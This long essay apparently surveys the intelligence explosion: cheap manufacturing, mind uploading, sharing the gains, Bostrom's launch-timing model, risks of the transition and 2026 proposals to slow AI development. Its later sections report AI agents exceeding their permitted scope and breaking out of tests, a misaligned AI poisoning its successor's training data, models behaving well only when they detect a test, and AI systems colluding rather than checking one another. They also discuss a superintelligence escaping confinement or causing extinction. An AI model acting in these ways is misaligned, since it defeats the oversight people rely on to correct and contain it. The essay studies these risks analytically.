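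Forecasts of chaotic systems, such as the weather, would also be hard to improve. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately would offset about ten doublings, so the forecast would stay useful for only about 20 days longer.

### Cheap goods and scarce land

Broderick expected material plenty to come from home machines he called mints. A mint would take cheap raw materials and a digital design and assemble the product atom by atom. It could also copy itself. If every mint made one copy a week, one mint could become a billion in 30 weeks, and most goods would then cost little more than their materials, energy and designs.

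The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who described molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His best evidence was that living cells already contain ribosomes, machines that build proteins from instructions. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines wouldn't need such fingers, because they would guide reactive molecules into place. The US National Research Council concluded in a 2006 review that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing could achieve, and called for experiments.

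According to Broderick, many scientists in 2001 thought nanotechnology's near-term prospects only slightly more credible than parapsychology. He gave both a five on his ten-point scale of bogosity. Drexler had warned in 1988 that the field would attract "flaky thinkers". Nobody has yet built anything like a mint, but AI's progress with proteins is relevant because Drexler proposed in 1981 designing proteins first and then using them to build more capable molecular machines. Chan and colleagues include atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward.

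Altman suggests that people could build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and that these could then run mines, trucks and factories to make more robots. This route to plenty doesn't need molecular machines. He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. An average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours in 2025, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity for about 29,000 queries. But electricity may be scarce. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* describes energy as the binding constraint on building chips.

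Cheap manufacturing wouldn't make everything cheap, because a product's price also depends on inputs that are still scarce. Robots might build a house for almost nothing, but it would still need a plot of land. Suppose a family spends 30% of its income on land and the rest on things that robots can make. If those things fall to a tenth of their price, the family can afford its old way of life on 37% of its income. But if every family uses the money it saves to bid for homes in the same pleasant places, land prices will rise and landowners will get much of the gain.

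Energy is less scarce than land in the long run. People use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth receives more than 170,000 terawatts from the Sun. But if energy use rose by 30% a year, the pace that economists call explosive growth, it would pass that total in about 35 years. Machines could delay this by using energy more efficiently. Neither wealth nor efficiency can make status less scarce, because only a tenth of a society's members can be in its top tenth.

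### Enhanced and copied minds

Amodei also hopes AI will help people change how their own minds work. He expects treatments for most mental illnesses within his 5-to-10-year timeframe, as well as ways to improve concentration and mood in healthy people. Drugs such as caffeine already do this to some extent, but his larger hopes depend on understanding the brain much better than anyone does now. Kurzweil expects a much greater change, with people merging with computers by around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Altman thinks some people will choose to "plug in" while many others go on living much as they do today.

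Uploading a mind to a computer could offer more than any drug, because an uploaded person could think faster, keep backup copies in case of accidents and live as long as someone paid for the computer. Amodei considers uploading almost certainly possible in principle but thinks it will probably take longer than the decade he discusses. In *Racing toward the spike*, Broderick (2004) guesses it might arrive in 2040 or 2050.

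Uploading would save a person's life only if the copy were the same person. If a scanner copied someone's brain without harming it, the original and the copy would remember the same childhood but have separate experiences from then on. If the original died the next day, the copy's survival wouldn't seem to help the original. Destroying the brain during the scan wouldn't obviously make the copy the same person either. Chalmers discusses this argument but also gives one on the other side. If surgeons replaced a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that did the same job, there would be no obvious moment at which the patient ceased to exist. He therefore thinks gradual uploading would be safer.

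The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that we should perhaps care whether someone in the future has our memories, plans and character, rather than whether that person is us. More than one future person might have them. An experiment is unlikely to settle whether a copy is the same person as the original, because the copy would remember being the original and would probably claim to be the same person either way.

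Copies could also be very poor. In a passage that Broderick quotes, Hanson argues that if copying were fast and cheap, people would make so many copies that the typical one would earn little more than subsistence. For example, suppose an upload earns $50,000 a year and costs $1,000 a year to run. A copy would earn $49,000 more than it costs, so people would keep making copies, and the extra workers would push wages down. If wages halve whenever the number of workers quadruples, they fall to $1,000 when there are 2,500 times as many workers. Total wages are then 50 times what they were at the start, but each worker earns only enough to cover its running costs.

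Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves, but if one in a hundred was willing, its copies would soon outnumber the other 99. This is Malthus's argument about population, applied to copies that can start work at once instead of children who take twenty years to grow up. A law could limit copying, but it would have to apply wherever there were enough computers to run the copies.

Hanson adds that uploads who limited their copying could turn their savings into "fabulous wealth". Subsistence might also be quite comfortable for someone who can't go hungry and lives in a pleasant simulation. Broderick questions whether uploads would stay separate people, since they might rewrite their own minds and link them together. Uploads would have to compete with AI that had never been human. If that AI did the same work for less than it costs to run an upload, uploads without savings couldn't afford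 to stay switched on.

### Who would share in the gains

People with bodies could face the same competition. In "Tearing Toward the Spike", Broderick asked why the rich would let the poor have machines that could free them from want. He wrote that some optimists expected the rich to share out of kindness, and others out of prudence. He put more weight on the benefit to everyone of having more people inventing things and correcting mistakes, as happens with open-source software. He also doubted that anyone could keep the machines from spreading for long when information moved freely and making things was cheap.

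Both of Broderick's reasons look weaker now. If AI is better than people at inventing things and correcting mistakes, a rich society gains little from one more human mind. Companies can also restrict access to AI more easily than anyone could restrict machines that copy themselves at home, because the best models run in large data centres and depend on chips from a few factories.

Amodei expects human work to keep its value at first. If AI can do 90% of a job, a worker can spend all day on the other 10% and get up to ten times as much done. Even if AI becomes better at everything, employers may still need people while AI is expensive or in short supply. But no employer has a reason to pay a person much more than a machine costs for the same work. If a machine does a day's office work for 50 cents, a person doing that work would earn too little to live on. Amodei thinks AI will eventually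 be so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

Sharing the gains needn't cost the owners of the machines much. If output per person rose tenfold and governments divided a tenth of it equally, everyone would receive today's average income. But governments would have to collect the tax, and people whose labour nobody needs couldn't demand a share by going on strike. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one company or country. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complains that Altman uses his essay to try to convince readers that everything will be fine when, in thezvi's view, by default it won't be.

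Poor countries might benefit from new medicine sooner than from faster growth. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Some advances would make this easier. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine is simpler to distribute than a drug people need every time they catch the disease. He is less confident about incomes. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year, which would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output per person from about $2,000 to $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's present level.

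### A life without needed work

Even people with plenty of money might miss being useful. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argues that advanced technology could remove the practical reasons for much of what people do, even outside their jobs. Someone who runs to stay healthy could take a pill instead. An AI that predicted a shopper's taste could choose better clothes than the shopper would, and a robot might look after children better than their parents could.

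Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People could enjoy great pleasure and beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves goals that a machine can't achieve for them, such as reaching a summit on foot. Other purposes could come from their ties to particular people and traditions. If you promise a friend that you'll write a song yourself, you can't keep that promise by having a machine write a better one.

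Amodei similarly points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. Chess supports his point, since millions of people still enjoy playing it although computers play far better. But a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed during the Depression, found that unemployed residents became apathetic and borrowed fewer library books, although they had much more time to read. They had also lost their income and standing among their neighbours, so the study can't show how people would live if nobody needed to work and everyone had enough.

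### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting for these benefits has a cost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares creating superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then increases average life expectancy as long as

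(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years instead, the limit falls to 33%.

The limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the danger, it may be better to wait, and the right time to launch is when another year's deaths would outweigh another year's gain in safety. The table uses the formula from Bostrom's simplest timing model.

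| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

The risks at launch, shown in the last column, may be harder to accept than the waiting times. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best policy under the model is to launch superintelligence while it still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

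Bostrom's more detailed models include people who care less about the distant future or value their thousandth year less than their fortieth. Both factors usually lead to longer waits before launch, though seldom very long ones. He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months to a few years before using the system widely. Old, sick and poor people would generally gain more from an early launch than healthy young people, who have more time to wait.

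The time needed for drug trials makes little difference to the first calculation. If people went on dying at today's rate for ten years after a successful launch, the limit would fall only from 97% to about 96%. The limit depends much more on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years, for which there is no direct evidence.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and that he has left out the interests of future generations. This omission matters because extinction would also prevent every later life. Bostrom did count those lives in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), and argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

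The case for hurrying also depends on whether people need superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom imagines us learning that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years without it. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might then be reasonable, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. Amodei thinks that AI scientists somewhat better than the best humans could cure most diseases and perhaps slow ageing. If he is right, people who want very long lives could have more reason to use such systems for medicine first and wait longer for superintelligence.

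## How the transition could go wrong

Bostrom's comparison with surgery assumes that the transition could end in disaster. That worry is as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence often drop this condition, as Gizmodo points out. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

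Good's condition is awkward because people would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. A docile machine might explain the method honestly, but such a machine needs the least control. A machine that wasn't docile could give bad instructions, and perhaps nobody would be clever enough to notice.

Vinge thought a machine with superhuman intelligence would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Drexler had suggested confining the machine and examining its results before using them. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly. Five minutes for the captors would be more than nine years for the prisoner, who Vinge thought would surely find a way out. He also doubted that built-in rules would help. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition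 would favour the more dangerous machine.

People would build a superintelligence in order to act on its answers, and it could use those answers to escape confinement. Without such a way out, extra thinking time would not help it. Vinge's argument that competition would favor machines without strict rules is less certain, since customers may prefer a reliable machine to a slightly cleverer one that ignores instructions.

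Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known early warning in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He worried about robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines because all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, one self-copying machine can become many. Small groups might also build such things without rare materials or large factories. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He had little faith in technical defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, but Joy feared it might attack the living world, much as an immune system can attack its own body.

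Broderick thought the risks were worth taking. He expected the Spike to bring very long lives and material plenty, so he had more to lose from giving it up than Joy did. Neither man could say how large the risks were.

### Defences that can't keep up

Most of these dangers could arise without an intelligence explosion. A faster transition mainly leaves people less time to deal with them. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson says that caution matters most when the most extreme risks appear, and that an explosion would rush people through that period.

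Speed wouldn't matter much if it helped attackers and defenders equally. Chan and colleagues think this could happen in computer security, where AI can find flaws and write both attacks and repairs. But defenders may still be slower, because somebody at a hospital or a power company may have to approve and install each repair.

Biology is more worrying because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make a vaccine, deliver it and give it to one person at a time. Even if AI cut the time to design a vaccine from a month to a day, production and delivery might still take 100 days. If infections doubled every five days, they could grow about a millionfold before the first injections. Quarantine would slow the spread, but it also depends on how quickly people act.

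The order of discoveries matters too. If an AI that can help design a virus arrives a year before good safeguards against misuse, the year in between would be dangerous. Other discoveries would favour defenders, so faster progress doesn't increase every risk.

### Flaws that pass to the next generation

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. Alignment research tries to prevent this, and at present people can look for problems before they train the next model. As AI takes over more of the research, people will have fewer chances to look and may lose the skills to understand what they find. Developers could use other AI systems to check, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent models have become harder to oversee.

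A misaligned system that helps build its successor could also "poison" it, for example by altering the training data so that the successor shares its goals. The Anthropic Institute therefore expects security, monitoring and the shaping of AI behaviour to matter much more once AI can build its own successors.

Small risks add up over many generations. If each generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody catches, and flaws persist, the chance of getting through 50 generations without one is about 61%. If better checks catch nine out of ten of those flaws, the chance rises to 95%. People would have two years to examine each generation if the 50 were spread over a century, but about a week in an explosion that lasted a year.

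Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one that would replace it, which might slow the transition. A misaligned AI would have its own alignment problem, since it couldn't be sure that its successor would share its goals. But Good also saw that letting the machine improve itself would get around this.

In tests during 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted outside their permitted scope, and some gained access to computers they weren't supposed to reach. These agents were far from superintelligent, so the incidents show that containment can fail well before an AI is as capable as the prisoner Vinge imagined. They aren't evidence of a wish to take over, because the agents were working on tasks that people had given them.

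People might also lose control without any machine breaking a rule. Joy quotes a passage he found in a book by Kurzweil about a society that lets machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones. Eventually the decisions become too complicated for people, who can't switch the machines off because they depend on them. This drift would be hard to resist because each step would be sensible. Joy was disturbed to learn that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, but he still thought the reasoning had merit.

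### When a small lead becomes decisive

Even an AI that did exactly what it was told could be dangerous, depending on who gave the orders. Courts, elections, rival companies and foreign armies limit what any one group can do. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while nobody can plan and act far better than everyone else. A country with a modest lead in military research might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, perhaps starting with cyberwarfare.

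The danger also exists within countries. Someone with secret access to a company's best AI could use it to manipulate important officials. A person who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers, police and civil servants to obey, and some may refuse. In the longer run, machines might take over their work, and someone who controlled the machines would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Good wanted there eventually to be only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. This would remove that danger but make the danger of unchecked power much worse, since whoever controlled the machine would have no rival.

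A country that expects to fall hopelessly behind also has a reason to attack before it does. In a March 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and former Google head Eric Schmidt warned that an American race for superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive strike, perhaps by China. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes their alternative, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No country would try to build superintelligence alone, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project.

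Experts at the research organisation RAND called the theory's assumptions optimistic. Cloud computing spreads the work over many places, so rivals may have no single site to disable. They may also struggle to find out how far a project has got, as countries did with nuclear weapons. This uncertainty could be worse than having no deterrence, because a frightened government might strike a project that was years from success. If the conflict became a nuclear war, it would be one of the disasters Broderick lists as ways to miss the Spike altogether.

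### The case for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Developers adjust an enormous network until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can read the finished network to find out what it will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people now use artificial sweeteners to get the taste without the calories, and contraception to have sex without having children.

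In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a superintelligence would want things connected with its training in ways nobody could predict, and very few of those things would require living people. Even without hating anyone, it would have other uses for the energy and materials that keep us alive, and a reason to stop us from building a rival. They don't claim to know how it would defeat us, just as a weak chess player can't say which moves Kasparov will use to win.

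They also think people would get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. An alignment method might work on every AI too weak to kill us and then fail on the first one strong enough to, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. They want governments to stop anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere.

The comparison with evolution may be too pessimistic. Developers can test a model, then retrain it or throw it away, whereas evolution had no way to check human beings halfway through and change the process. Humans also still love their children, so our goals haven't drifted entirely from what evolution favoured. But testers learn little from a model that behaves well only because it detects a test.

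Chan and colleagues give several reasons why an intelligence explosion might go better, one of which is that AI could speed up alignment research as well. AI has already outdone human experts on one safety problem, but progress in alignment is harder to measure than progress in capability. Researchers can time a training program to see whether it got faster, while a failed alignment method may look exactly like one that worked until the AI has enough power to act differently.

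AI may also become superhuman at some things, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it surpasses people at everything. This would give people time to learn from systems that are dangerous in only one way. That time would help more at the start of the transition than at the end, because somebody would still eventually have to trust a system that was better than people at everything.

The third reason is that several developers might reach similar levels at about the same time, so that no AI could defeat all the others. Their systems could check one another's work and report anything suspicious. But this depends on the systems having different flaws, and if companies use similar training methods, their systems may go wrong in similar ways. Even systems with different goals might find it easier to bargain with each other than with us, so their rivalry might not protect us.

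The book makes a good case that extinction could happen without malice or an obvious mistake. Its case that extinction is nearly certain is much less convincing, because it requires every developer to fail at alignment and every one of these replies to fail.

### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a simple economic model to work out how long a society should run its most advanced AI if it knows the yearly risk of extinction. In one example, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

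To compare the gain with the risk, Jones needs a value for staying alive. American figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a typical person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so by this calculation society should carry on.

As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and staying alive is worth more. In the version where well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a year of life is worth ten years' consumption once people are 55 times as rich. The expected loss from another year's extinction risk then equals the 10% gain in consumption, so this is the time to stop. Getting there takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three.

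If the risk is 2% a year instead, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but thinks the plausible range easily includes both. The answer also changes greatly if well-being levels off faster as people get richer. Under one common assumption of this kind, society should stop running the AI after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

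Longer lives justify much larger risks than greater wealth does. In a second model, under the same assumption, Jones finds that society should accept a one-time extinction risk of about 5% for faster growth alone. If the AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. This agrees with Bostrom's result because both analyses treat extinction as many individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the end of humanity worse than that. His model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

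### Can anyone choose the speed?

Waiting is possible only if the people building AI can agree to it. Vinge thought they couldn't, because anyone who gave up an advance would leave it to a competitor. In 2026 the leading companies began saying they would like to slow down but couldn't do it alone.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed in June that the top AI companies find a coordinated way to pause, while OpenAI argued for a different approach. According to Dawn, Anthropic said that one company could pause immediately, but that this would do little except change who was in front. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had cooperated.

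In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the text printed by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because they don't yet exist. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, so the statement was more cautious than the headlines suggested. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it.

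Support for a slower pace grew quickly in September. The legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

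Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* summarises the most detailed plan, which Amodei published. Under the plan, independent evaluators would have offices, badges and laptops inside each company, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this. Amodei also ranked international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The hardest would be a general slowdown or pause.

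Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A shared speed limit would also make any lead less dangerous. A six-month lead amounts to five years of ordinary progress if AI speeds progress up tenfold, but only one year if AI doubles it, so rivals would have less reason to panic.

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause training briefly. Altman said that the July incident, in which the company's agents broke out of a test, forced it to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced another pause, this time for two weeks, in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the head of a safety non-profit called this a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. OpenAI has since automated part of the decision to pause. According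 to Fortune (2026), its monitoring tools alert staff to worrying behaviour and pause the work if nobody resolves the alert within 30 minutes. But a two-week pause sets a company back far less than stopping for a year while competitors carry on.

### Who opposes a slowdown, and how it could go wrong

President Trump resisted the September proposals, and his administration has long preferred light regulation so that American companies stay ahead of China's. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, said the international cooperation needed for a slowdown is "highly unrealistic" at present. A slowdown would also be expensive. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. Any delay would postpone cures and other benefits too.

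Smaller AI companies object that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones and that a freeze would keep it there. New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) includes his comments and reports a lawsuit in which four customers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down. The customers said this would delay improvements to products they pay for. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request for an exemption from competition law, arguing that it would let a few companies write the rules for everyone.

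This is a strong objection to a private agreement or to a freeze on every company. It is weaker against a public limit that applies only to the most capable systems, since a company six months behind could keep working until it caught up. Chan and colleagues favour such a threshold for reporting and audits. Their options for controlling the pace include capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period and giving governments a way to pause particular research jobs in a data centre.

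Governments could abuse such powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. That company could then gain the decisive lead the policy was meant to prevent.

Any agreement between rivals also needs a way to catch cheats. Joy argued that verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests by their radioactivity, but a data centre training a dangerous AI may look much like one running an ordinary business. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* suggests that the scale of AI's computing infrastructure would complicate enforcement. But huge data centres are hard to hide and only a few factories make the best chips, which could make enforcement easier.

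That advantage shrinks as software improves. If training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, the pace Chan and colleagues use, then after about 15 months a developer needs only a tenth as much computing power to train an equally capable model. A limit based on computing power would have to fall just as quickly, and inspectors would have to watch a growing number of ordinary data centres.
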